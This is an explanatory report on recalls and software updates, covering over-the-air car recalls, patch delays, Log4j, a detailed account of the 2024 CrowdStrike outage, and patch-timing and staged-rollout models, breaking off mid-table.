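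A firm that keeps a customer list can also avoid some bad publicity. At the CPSC workshop, a consultant described a recall of $8,000 bicycle frames in which the company contacted all 425 buyers directly. In return, CPSC agreed not to issue a big press release.

A register good enough for recalls reduces customers' privacy because it shows what they own and where they live. For medical implants, it also reveals something about their health. A federal privacy law that limits who may use motor vehicle records allows their use for safety recalls, but states may give them to only a few aggregators. In a focus group that CPSC commissioned, participants liked getting recall notices by email, but some didn't want to give their email address for fear of spam. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* (2018), a request for information from companies, asked whether registration works better when firms don't collect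 marketing data at the same time. That seems likely, although giving up the data would also remove one of a firm's reasons for running the scheme.

The operator of a hosted AI model can avoid most of this expense and intrusion. It answers every request itself, so it needs to know only which of its machines run the faulty version, not who the users are or where they live. Once it has replaced the model on those machines, users get the corrected version with their next request, even if they have never heard of the fault. The operator would need contact details only to warn people about answers they had already received.

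## What changes when the remedy is a software update?

Software updates solve much of the problem of finding owners, which hampers recalls of cars and toasters. A connected device contacts its maker regularly, so the maker can correct it without knowing who owns it. Carmakers that send the remedy over the air have typically corrected more than 90 percent of the recalled vehicles, and much faster than workshops do. Updates have a poorer record on computers, where the user or an employer often decides when to install them.

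### How an update channel works

Details differ between products, but a typical update runs like this:

1. The device sends the maker's server its model and the version of its software.
2. The server replies with a description of the newest version for that model. The description includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the update file. The device checks the maker's digital signature on the description.
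3. The device downloads the file, calculates the hash for itself and compares the two. If anyone has altered the file, the codes differ and the device discards it.
4. The device installs the new version, often in a spare part of its storage so that the old version stays intact.
5. It restarts with the new version. Many devices go back to the old one if the new one fails to start.
6. It reports its new version number to the server.

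The maker creates the signature with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so an attacker who takes over the server or the user's Wi-Fi still can't pass off a malicious program as an update. But a signature only proves where an update came from, so a faulty update from the real maker still passes the signature check, as CrowdStrike's did.

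An attacker could also offer the device an old version that has a known security hole but carries the maker's valid signature. Many devices therefore refuse any version older than the one they have. This stops attackers from undoing a good fix, but it also makes a bad one harder to roll back, since the maker may have to reissue the old software under a new version number.

An update channel can automate three of the six steps of a correction: identifying the affected units, reaching them and applying the remedy. It can only partly automate verifying the remedy, because the device reports which version it is running, and the maker can't tell from this whether the new version fixes the fault. People still have to detect the fault and decide what to do about it.

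### Recalls over the air

Over-the-air updates were all or part of the remedy for 15 percent of the vehicles recalled in the United States in 2025. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts about 2.0 million such vehicles in 2021, 6.8 million in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. Tesla accounted for 96 percent of them in 2023, but by 2025 Ford accounted for more than half and Tesla for only 15 percent.

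A software update can repair a product before its owner is notified of the recall. Tesla recalled about 1.1 million cars because a closing power window could press too hard on a hand or arm before reversing. The corrected software began to reach cars on 15 February 2023, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Enhance Automatic Window Reversal System*. Tesla started notifying owners only on 31 March. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V702* (2026) shows that the company had remedied 67 percent of the cars in that first quarter, so most owners had the repair before they could have read the letter about it. By the end of June the share was 93 percent.

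Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, which did too little to stop drivers from misusing it, was larger and faster still. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers just over 2 million cars. Tesla had remedied 89.7 percent of them by the first report and 98.8 percent by the eighth.

Tesla's completion rates were lower when a mechanic had to do the work. In its recall for seat belts that could come loose from their anchors, the rate started at 25 percent and reached 87.4 percent after eight quarters (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488*, 2025). In its recall for badly secured second-row seats, the rate was 74.3 percent after eight quarters and 79 percent after eleven (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130*, 2026).

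Volvo's figures show a similar gap. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) covers a software fault that could make the brakes fail, and its *Recall Quarterly Report 25V179* (2026) covers batteries that could short-circuit.

| Recall | Remedy | Vehicles | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot | Over the air | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.8% (eighth) |
| Tesla, windows | Over the air | 1,096,762 | 67.3% | 99.3% (eighth) |
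| Volvo, brakes | Over the air | 11,469 | 96.7% | 99.3% (third) |
| Tesla, seat belts | Workshop | 15,869 | 25.0% | 87.4% (eighth) |
| Volvo, batteries | Workshop | 7,483 | 45.9% | 85.1% (fifth) |

The difference in exposure is larger than the final rates suggest. Adding up the share of cars still uncorrected at each of the eight quarterly reports gives 0.26 for the Autopilot recall and 2.49 for the seat-belt recall. At about 91 days a quarter, that is roughly 23 days of exposure per car for Autopilot and 227 for the seat belts. The estimate is crude because it uses only one count per quarter and leaves out the time before the first report, but these limits alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Even so, the Autopilot recall still had 23,728 uncorrected cars at the end of its eighth quarter, more than the seat-belt recall had at the start.

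NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* repeats the agency's warning against such comparisons, citing parts shortages. But avoiding those shortages is one of the advantages of a software remedy, so their effect arguably belongs in the comparison.

Vehicle age is a more serious problem for the comparison. Most cars that can take over-the-air updates are fairly new, and NHTSA puts the usual recall completion rate for cars up to three years old at around 87 percent. That rate is a fairer benchmark for over-the-air recalls than the average for all cars. But the Autopilot recall included cars as old as the 2013 Model S, according to *TESLA MODEL S 2013*, Justia's copy of NHTSA's recall notice, so its completion rate would normally have been below 87 percent.

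Lucid sold its first car in late 2021, so all its cars were new, which helps separate the effect of an update from the effect of a car's age. NHTSA's list doesn't identify the over-the-air recalls, but the sizes of three Lucid recalls add up exactly to the company's over-the-air total for 2023, so those three were probably the over-the-air ones. Their completion rates were 98.5, 94.2 and 92.9 percent, compared with 93.9 and 91.1 percent for Lucid's two other recalls. The advantage of an update may therefore be small when owners would have brought the car in anyway. Updates should help most once the cars are on their second or third owner.

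Over-the-air recalls by other makers also did well when matched by size in the same way. General Motors reached 95.4 percent in a recall of 60,154 vehicles, and Jaguar Land Rover reached 94.3 percent in a recall of 6,422.

The missing few percent are hard to interpret. Tesla reported no scrapped, stolen or exported cars in the Autopilot recall, even after two years. The recall covered 2 million cars, some of them ten years old, so there must have been some. Some of the 23,728 cars that Tesla never updated are probably wrecks, which NHTSA's formula would have removed from the total if Tesla had reported them. If so, the true completion rate is slightly above 98.8 percent. Other cars may have been parked for months without a connection.

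A high completion rate is also weak evidence that the remedy works well. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot update was adequate, after cars that already had the update crashed. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers.

### Volvo's rear cameras

In 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 US cars because the rear camera image might not appear when the driver reversed, a fault it had to correct twice. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) shows that Volvo made fast progress, remedying a third of the cars by the first report, in July 2025, and 381,641 of them, or 92 percent, by January 2026. The rate was almost 99 percent excluding cars that Volvo classed as unreachable, scrapped, stolen or exported.

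But customers kept complaining about cameras that failed after the repair, according to *Volvo Backup Camera Recall Affects 443,000 Vehicles*, a report on the website CarComplaints. Volvo investigated and issued a second recall, which replaced the first and covered the same number of US cars. NHTSA's notice of the new recall states that cars already repaired under the old one need the new remedy too, so the 381,641 cars recorded as repaired had not received a lasting fix.

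The second remedy wasn't instant either. Volvo made the final software available to dealers on 16 February 2026 and planned to send it over the air in phases after that. Its letter to owners explained that they could avoid a trip to the dealer by accepting the over-the-air update. They could then check that their car was running version 5.0.5. Waiting for the owner's consent can therefore delay a fix even when the maker can send it directly to the car.

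NHTSA's count of over-the-air recalls includes these cars twice. Volvo's total for 2025 is 837,771 vehicles, the sum of two camera recalls of 413,151 each and the brake recall of 11,469. The full 2025 count of 4.4 million therefore covers at most 4.0 million different vehicles.

Failures of this kind may be one reason why NHTSA puts recalls with over-the-air remedies on its list of "high risk" recalls, alongside those involving air bags and school buses. A workshop fits a faulty part to one car at a time, and a mechanic may notice the fault, whereas a software maker can install the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cars before the first complaint arrives.

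### Software remedies for faulty hardware

A software update can't repair a dangerous battery, but it can make the battery less useful to its owner, as Samsung did with the Galaxy Note 7. Samsung released the phone in August 2016, then recalled it in September and handed out replacements because some of the batteries had caught fire. Some of the replacements also caught fire. In October Samsung stopped making the phone, and the US recall grew to about 1.9 million units.

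Samsung then used software updates to pressure the remaining owners to return their phones. One update limited charging to 60 percent of the battery's capacity. In December, when owners had returned about 93 percent of the US phones, Samsung announced another update that would stop the remaining phones, roughly 130,000, from charging at all.

The phone company Verizon at first declined to send the second update to its customers. It argued that customers with no other phone might be unable to reach their families or the emergency services during the holiday season. Verizon relented in January 2017. Its objection applies to any remedy that disables a product remotely, since the maker can't tell who depends on the product.

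Samsung said that month that owners had returned 96 percent of the roughly 3 million phones sold worldwide, far above the rate of about 6 percent that CPSC has reported for consumers in ordinary recalls. The updates can't explain most of the returns, because the great majority of US owners had returned their phones before Samsung announced the update that stopped the phones from charging. Samsung also offered them refunds or exchanges, airlines banned the phone, and the fires were in the news for weeks. The updates probably mattered most for the last few percent of owners, who had ignored everything else.

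Some devices have updates that are too risky to install at home. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because an attacker within radio range could have reprogrammed them. The remedy was new firmware, the software built into a device. Patients didn't need surgery, but they had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode.

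The FDA estimated, based on Abbott's earlier updates, that the update had a 0.003 percent chance of making a pacemaker stop working altogether, or about 14 failures across all 465,000 devices. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so doctors had to weigh a small known risk against one that was hard to estimate. The FDA suggested that patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat have the update somewhere with emergency pacing equipment. The clinic visit slowed the recall, but it meant someone could help if the update went wrong.

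### Patches that don't get installed

Cars are well suited to software remedies because one company usually controls both the car's software and the channel that updates it. An office computer runs programs from dozens of vendors, each with its own patches, and the owner may have turned off automatic updates.

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson, Bilge and colleagues (2015) tracked the patching of 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, such as browsers and document readers, using records that the security company Symantec collected from 8.4 million computers over five years. For the median flaw, at most 14 percent of the vulnerable computers had the patch by the time someone released code to exploit the flaw. These data are well over a decade old, and browsers in particular now update themselves with much less help from the user, so the 14 percent is best read as a measure of how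 badly patching can go when it depends on users.

Their findings on shared code are less dated. Vendors often build the same code into different programs, and each vendor must then patch its own. For 80 flaws that affected two programs, the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. A user who promptly updated one program could still be open to attack through the other. Attackers could also exploit old copies of a program that the user had forgotten about.

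Log4j is the best-known recent example of the problem. It is free logging code that programmers have built into a vast number of other programs. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take control of a machine by getting it to log a particular line of text. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released a fix within days, but the fix was incomplete and they had to issue further versions that month.

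Log4j can't update itself on the machines that run it, so each vendor had to put the corrected code into its own product, and each customer had to install the result. Many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, so they faced the same traceability problem as a supermarket that can't tell which farm grew its spinach. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

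Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode (2023) examined more than 38,000 programs for its *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities*. It found that 38 percent used a version of Log4j with a known flaw, though only 2.8 percent still had the original flaw of December 2021. Programmers had evidently responded to the emergency, but many hadn't otherwise kept the code up to date. Veracode's customers pay to have their programs checked, so other companies may well do worse.

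Much of the delay in patching comes from reasonable decisions. Suppose a company tests each patch for a week and then installs it at the next monthly maintenance slot. The wait for the slot averages about 15 days, so the typical machine stays vulnerable for about three weeks. Skipping the test would save a week, but the company would then have to trust that the vendor hadn't made a mistake like Volvo's. Laptops that are switched off or away from the network take longer to patch.

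Sometimes there is no patch to install. About 32 percent of the programs in Veracode's sample used a branch of Log4j that its maintainers had stopped supporting in 2015. Those programs will keep the branch's known flaws until programmers move them to a newer one, which can mean rewriting part of the program. Owners of an old phone or router usually can't change the software themselves. Once the maker ends support, they can replace the device or disconnect it from the internet, but the maker no longer sends them notices telling them to do so.

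## How did one CrowdStrike update crash 8.5 million computers?

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Log4j patches had spread slowly because thousands of companies had to act before a fix reached their machines, but CrowdStrike could send its file without anyone having to approve it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download a replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

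### What the Falcon sensor does

The sensor is the part of Falcon, CrowdStrike's security product, that runs on each customer's computer. It monitors what programs do, compares this with behaviour typical of attackers, and can stop a program whose behaviour matches.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory, hardware and all other programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), running there lets the sensor detect each new process and each file that a program writes, changes or deletes, and block malware before it reaches the disk. The sensor also loads early during startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

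The drawback is that mistakes in the kernel are much more serious. If a web browser tries to read memory it shouldn't, Windows closes the browser. If kernel code does the same, Windows stops the whole computer, because the error may already have damaged data that everything else depends on.

CrowdStrike changes what the sensor does in two ways. One is to release a new version with new code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a slow process for these releases, with automated and manual tests, a trial on the company's own computers and another with early adopters. Customers can also stay one or two versions behind.

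The other way is to send the existing sensor a small file of settings, known as Rapid Response Content, that changes what it looks for. CrowdStrike uses these files to react quickly to new kinds of attack. In July 2024 it didn't release them in stages, and customers couldn't delay them. A bank that kept its sensor two versions behind would still have received the faulty file along with everyone else, provided the sensor was version 7.11, from February 2024, or later.

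### The missing 21st value

Each of these files relies on a template built into the sensor. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the template's fields with patterns, which the sensor compares with activity on the computer. Version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to each other.

The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for almost five months because CrowdStrike's engineers always put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value.

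On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more completed forms, and one of them had a real pattern in the 21st field. The crash then happened as follows:

1. The computer received a new version of Channel File 291, which carries the forms for this template.
2. Windows notified the sensor that a program was using a named pipe.
3. The sensor collected 20 values and made a list of their addresses in memory.
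4. To check the 21st pattern, the sensor looked for a 21st address. The list had ended, so it took whatever number came next in memory.
5. The sensor checked that this number wasn't zero, then treated it as an address and tried to read from it.
6. The address didn't lead to any valid memory. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, Windows stopped with a blue error screen.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. A check on the length of the list would have prevented it, and CrowdStrike wrote one within a week.

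The July update provided patterns, but the sensor's own code failed to supply one of the values to compare them with. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes this mismatch as an update that provided 21 fields to a sensor that expected 20, which is easy to misread. The bug that the July file triggered was therefore in code that had already passed through CrowdStrike's slow release process, including a staged rollout, in February.

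### Why no check caught it

CrowdStrike ran several checks, but they all missed the bug because none needed the missing 21st value. During development it ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. On 5 March it ran a stress test using a form designed to match every possible value. It then released four forms to customers between 5 March and 24 April, which worked as expected but didn't use the 21st field.

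Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked each file against the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so a file that used all 21 passed the check. To find the error, the validator would have had to compare the file with the number of values the sensor's code supplied.

Microsoft's certification of the sensor couldn't have caught the problem. CrowdStrike submits each new sensor version for certification and tests it with the latest channel files available at the time. The July file didn't exist when version 7.11 was certified.

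CrowdStrike says it released the July file because of the March stress test, the earlier successful releases and its trust in the validator. But the July file used a field that none of the four earlier releases had used, so their success was not evidence that the field worked. Loading the new file on an ordinary Windows computer and opening a named pipe would probably have revealed the fault in minutes, but CrowdStrike tested only the first form for each template this way. The Stack, a technology news site, similarly criticised the company for relying on the validator rather than testing how updates behaved on real machines.

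CrowdStrike doesn't say directly why it didn't stage the rollout of these files. Its descriptions suggest that it saw them as settings rather than code and wanted to send them out fast. The first reason is weak, since a program can crash on bad data as easily as on bad code. The second is better, because every hour of delay can leave customers open to a new attack. But the July file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so trying it on a small group for a few hours would probably have done little harm.

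CrowdStrike's shareholders, citing former employees, alleged in court that the company had no test plans or quality assurance team and that executives put speed above everything else, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The root cause analysis describes too many tests for the claim about test plans to be literally true, but CrowdStrike wrote that analysis itself. The judge dismissed the case in January 2026 because the shareholders hadn't plausibly shown an intent to defraud, which is a separate question from whether the testing was good enough.

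### The 78 minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11, which contains the bug |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four forms for the new template go out and work as expected |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike reverts it |
| 24 July, 5 pm Pacific time | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
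| 29 July, 5 pm Pacific time | About 99% are online |

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. If all of them received the file during the 78 minutes, an average of almost 109,000 machines received it each minute. The effect was larger than the small percentage suggests. Tokar (2026) points out in *The 21st Field* that the affected machines included a large share of those that run critical services. CrowdStrike's customers are organisations such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, whose computers tend to matter to many people besides the owner.

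Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. The file went out in the early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York, so many American office laptops were probably off, while servers that run all night were on. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that the first problems were noticed in Australia and that the incident grew as more companies came online in the morning. Since computers that connected after 05:27 UTC were safe, much of that growth must have been people arriving at work to find machines that had crashed earlier.

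### Repairing the machines by hand

Reverting the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed, because the faulty file was still on their disks. Each time one of these computers started, the sensor loaded early, read the file and usually crashed Windows again before the computer could download the corrected version. Some computers stayed on long enough after a restart to get it. For the others, a technician typically had to start the computer in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might first have to find and type in a long recovery key.

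The update channel delivered the faulty file to millions of computers in just over an hour, but the resulting crashes cut off the connection needed to deliver the fix. Falcon evidently had no working way to restore an earlier version of this file automatically.

The repair was simple, but many machines needed it. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro. If each took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or 100 hours each for a team of 100. At the same rate, 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, which is more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person.

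In this respect the outage resembled a physical recall, yet owners repaired their machines much faster than they repair recalled cars. One reason is that companies could tell which machines had the fault without being sent a letter, because those machines had stopped working. They also knew where the machines were, and many had staff to fix them. The repair gave CrowdStrike's customers back machines they couldn't use, while owners of cars with recalled air bags have to go without a car that still seems fine.

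The 97 percent recovery figure for 24 July in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compares the number of Windows sensors online with the number online before the update. It covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that had never crashed, whereas ITPro gives it as the share of affected devices that were working again.

If CrowdStrike had 20 million Windows sensors and 3 percent were still offline, that would be 600,000 machines, or about 7 percent of the 8.5 million that crashed, so the repair rate would be 93 percent. The figure of about 99 percent for 29 July is also hard to interpret, because the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week. Every machine might have been repaired by then, or tens of thousands might still have been waiting. ITPro reports that some companies took weeks to finish.

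### What the outage cost

Delta was the hardest-hit airline. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that it canceled an estimated 7,000 flights over five days, affecting more than a million customers, compared with about 1,500 flights at United Airlines. ITPro reports 5,000 cancellations for Delta, but Reuters, citing the airline, also reports more than 7,000. Delta says the disruption cost it about $500 million.

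Reuters lists banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines among the services disrupted, but gives no figures for them. The harm in these cases is also harder to count, because nobody keeps a public tally of postponed hospital appointments or failed payments the way airlines record each cancelled flight.

The most widely quoted estimate of the loss, $5.4 billion, covers only the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. It was made by Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, but ITPro presents it as the cost to affected companies in general. The worldwide loss must have been higher, since it would include smaller firms, foreign companies and stranded passengers. Delta's claimed loss alone would be about 9 percent of the $5.4 billion.

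CrowdStrike has directly borne a small part of this cost. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists outage expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. CrowdStrike reported another $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. The total of about $196 million is less than 4 percent of the Fortune 500 estimate, though it probably leaves out most of the value of the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep its customers.

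CrowdStrike's shareholders lost far more, at least for a time. The share price fell 32 percent over the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of market value. This loss gave the company a strong reason to avoid another outage, but it didn't compensate any customer.

### Who pays?

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Its claims include gross negligence, breach of contract, computer trespass and product defect. In May 2025 a judge dismissed part of the suit but let most of it proceed. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, and no court has yet ruled on who was responsible. AJC reports that CrowdStrike has also sued Delta.

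Much of the dispute is over why Delta took so much longer to recover than its rivals. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The gap between Delta's and United's recovery times suggests that something about Delta's own systems or response made matters worse. But this wouldn't excuse CrowdStrike for the original crash, and Delta, which had 40,000 servers to reset, may have had a harder job than its rivals.

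The US transport department looked into how Delta treated its customers and closed the case in June 2026. It found that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with their baggage. It didn't decide whether Delta or CrowdStrike should bear the losses.

Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025. It held that the Airline Deregulation Act (ADA), which stops states from applying their own laws to airline services, blocked the claims. CrowdStrike quotes the court as saying that suing it rather than the airlines "does not prevent ADA preemption". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about how far the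 Act reaches.

United's cyber insurer is refusing to cover the airline's CrowdStrike losses because it claims other parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A federal court in Illinois is handling the case.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists a fix for each gap that let the file through.

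| Gap | CrowdStrike's change | Status on 6 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the template's fields with the values supplied | A check when CrowdStrike builds the sensor | In use since 27 July |
| The sensor supplied 20 values and didn't check the length of the list | A 21st value and a length check | Due on affected versions by 9 August |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a real pattern in every field | Done |
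| The validator relied on the wrong number of fields | Further checks in the validator | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike tested only the first form for each template | Tests of every new form | Done |
| Every customer got the file at once | Staged rollout, with a pause to gather data at each stage | Done |
| Customers couldn't delay these files | Settings for where and when to accept them | Done, with more planned |

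The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of how it develops and releases its software.

CrowdStrike says that the failure of Channel File 291 can't happen again, which is believable because several of the fixes would each have prevented it. Most of the fixes deal with miscounted fields, so they are less reassuring about unforeseen bugs. A staged rollout, however, limits the damage from many kinds of fault, including ones that testing didn't catch. Customers who use the new settings to delay these files also wait longer for protection against new attacks.

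Moving security software out of the kernel would be a more fundamental fix, because a crash would then usually stop only the security program. In August 2024 CrowdStrike said that it moves functions out as Windows allows, but that much work remained before a strong security product could run entirely outside the kernel. CrowdStrike has an interest in keeping its kernel access, but its concern is reasonable, because a sensor that starts later or can monitor less of the system may miss some attacks.

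In 2025, Microsoft began giving security companies early access to tools for running their products outside the kernel. It also added quick machine recovery to Windows 11. If a computer repeatedly fails to start, it can connect to the internet from its recovery mode and download a fix from Microsoft. This could save a technician a trip to each machine, but only if the computer can get online in recovery mode and Microsoft has a fix ready.

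## How can an update be fast without failing everywhere at once?

A software maker can send an update to a few machines first, check that they still work, and widen the release over the following hours. If the update is a security patch, though, the remaining machines stay open to attack until they receive it. Sending an update to every machine at once, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024, protects them soonest but risks a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share one faulty component or update.

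### When to install a security patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed a rule for administrators who don't have the staff to test every patch. It compares two expected costs on day *t* after the vendor releases the patch. The administrator should install the patch on the first day when

*F*(*t*) × *R* + *I* ≤ *B*(*t*) × *H*

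Here *F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch is faulty, *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and *I* is the cost of installing the patch. *B*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in if the machine stays unpatched, and *H* is the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. *F*(*t*) falls as other people install the patch without trouble, while *B*(*t*) rises as more attackers learn to use the flaw. If recovering from a faulty patch costs $1,000, cleaning up after a break-in costs $20,000 and installation costs almost nothing, the administrator should install the patch once the chance of a break-in reaches a twentieth of the chance that the patch is faulty.

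To estimate *F*(*t*), Beattie and his co-authors looked up 136 security flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or pulled 20 of those patches, or 18 percent. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was faulty, and in one case took 500 days. Problems seemed to emerge more slowly after about 10 days and more slowly still after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

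Twenty faulty patches are little evidence for such precise advice. The median also implies that an administrator who waits 10 days will still install most of the faulty patches. After 17.5 days, vendors would have announced problems with 10 of the 112 patches, and 10 of the remaining 102 would still be faulty, so waiting that long lowers the risk only from 18 to 10 percent. The study also had no good data on *B*(*t*), so administrators have to estimate it themselves. According to a footnote, the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because somebody has to install a patch early for the others to learn whether it is faulty.

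Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, supplied some of the missing data on attacks. They collected 350 campaigns by 86 professional hacking groups between 2008 and 2020, and worked out which would have succeeded against companies with different update habits. The comparison covers roughly 70 campaigns that exploited flaws in five common programs, such as Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. Because reports of the attacks often gave only the month, they calculated each result twice, once assuming that the update came before an attack in the same month and once assuming that it came after.

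| Delay before updating | Campaigns that succeed if the update came first | Campaigns that succeed if the attack came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 58.3% |
| 1 month | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| 3 months | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 7 months | 86.1% | 87.5% |

On the more favourable assumption, delaying an update by one month multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 4.9, and delaying it by three months multiplies them by 9.1. On the other assumption, updating at once helps only slightly more than updating a month later. The data show that waiting for months is dangerous, but not whether a company should wait one day or ten.

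Di Tizio and colleagues also found that companies could skip most updates at little extra risk. A company that updated only after someone had published a flaw in its current version would have installed 44 updates over the 12 years, compared with 357 for one that installed every new version a month after its release. The two would have been about equally likely to suffer a successful attack. Fewer updates presumably mean fewer chances to install a faulty one, though the study didn't measure that risk.

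Waiting to patch has probably become more dangerous since 2020, because attackers can find the security hole by comparing the patched program with the old one. This has often taken an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will let attackers develop exploits very quickly once a patch is out.

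Attackers can start working from a fix to open-source software before most users know about the flaw, because anyone can read the code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97.1 percent of cases, the programmers had posted the fix before anyone formally published the flaw, with a median gap of 18 days. Users may have nothing to install during that time. *Aftershock* (2026) reports working attacks on Android phones that use 17 flaws already fixed in Linux, the system Android runs on. Most of the delay it measured fell between Google correcting its shared Android code and the correction reaching Google's own Pixel phones.

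A standard wait of 10 days is therefore hard to defend today for a serious flaw in a program that attackers can reach over the internet. But a hurried patch may not fix the flaw. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) found that 31.7 percent of the multi-patch fixes it studied took over a day to complete. Sometimes the vendor hadn't realised that its first patch was incomplete or had caused a new problem.

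### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, the maker chooses who installs the update first instead of waiting for volunteers. It might start with its own staff, move on to a small random group of customers, and then make the group about ten times larger at each stage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes such a system at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites. New software first handles employees' traffic, then that of free customers, and then that of paying customers. Free customers therefore bear more of the risk, which is arguably fair because they get the service for free, but they may not know this.

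Between stages, the maker runs health checks that compare the updated machines with the others on measures chosen in advance, such as crashes, error rates and response times. A crashed machine can't report its own crash, so the checks also have to count machines that have stopped reporting. If a measure crosses its limit, the system automatically stops the rollout and restores the old version.

Automatic rollback is harder when the update has disabled the machine. The machine then needs a recovery mode, a small program that starts before the main software and doesn't rely on it. This program could count failed starts and, after the third, load the last settings that worked. It must keep those settings where the update can't overwrite them.

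Customers may also want to decide when an update arrives. A hospital can refuse updates during surgery, and a bank can try a new version on its spare servers first. CrowdStrike added such controls after its outage. They let customers catch conflicts with their own programs that the maker couldn't have tested for, but they also let customers put off an urgent patch indefinitely. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that organisations set a target time for getting critical patches onto every affected machine, then ask which of their checks are necessary and which remain because of "bureaucratic inertia".

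A staged rollout needn't add much delay. Suppose a maker has a million customers' machines to patch. It updates 3,000 immediately, brings the total to 100,000 after four hours and updates the rest after eight. The delay causes about 316,000 unit-days of exposure (997,000 machines for four hours and 900,000 for another four). If each customer instead takes three weeks to test and install the patch, the exposure is 21 million unit-days, more than 60 times as much. But attackers can get the patch from the first 3,000 machines and study it, so a maker can't safely spread the stages over several weeks when the flaw is serious.

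### How large should the trial group be?

If an update makes each machine fail with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* machines all keep working is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the trial group shows at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault crashes 9 machines in 10, a test on one machine has a 90 percent chance of revealing it, a test on two has a 99 percent chance, and a test on three has a 99.9 percent chance. If it crashes 1 machine in 1,000, a test on 100 machines has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the maker needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 machines. For any rare fault, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/*p* machines, where *p* is the fraction of machines the fault crashes.

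| Trial group | Fault hits 9 in 10 | Fault hits 1 in 1,000 | Fault hits 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | Almost 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
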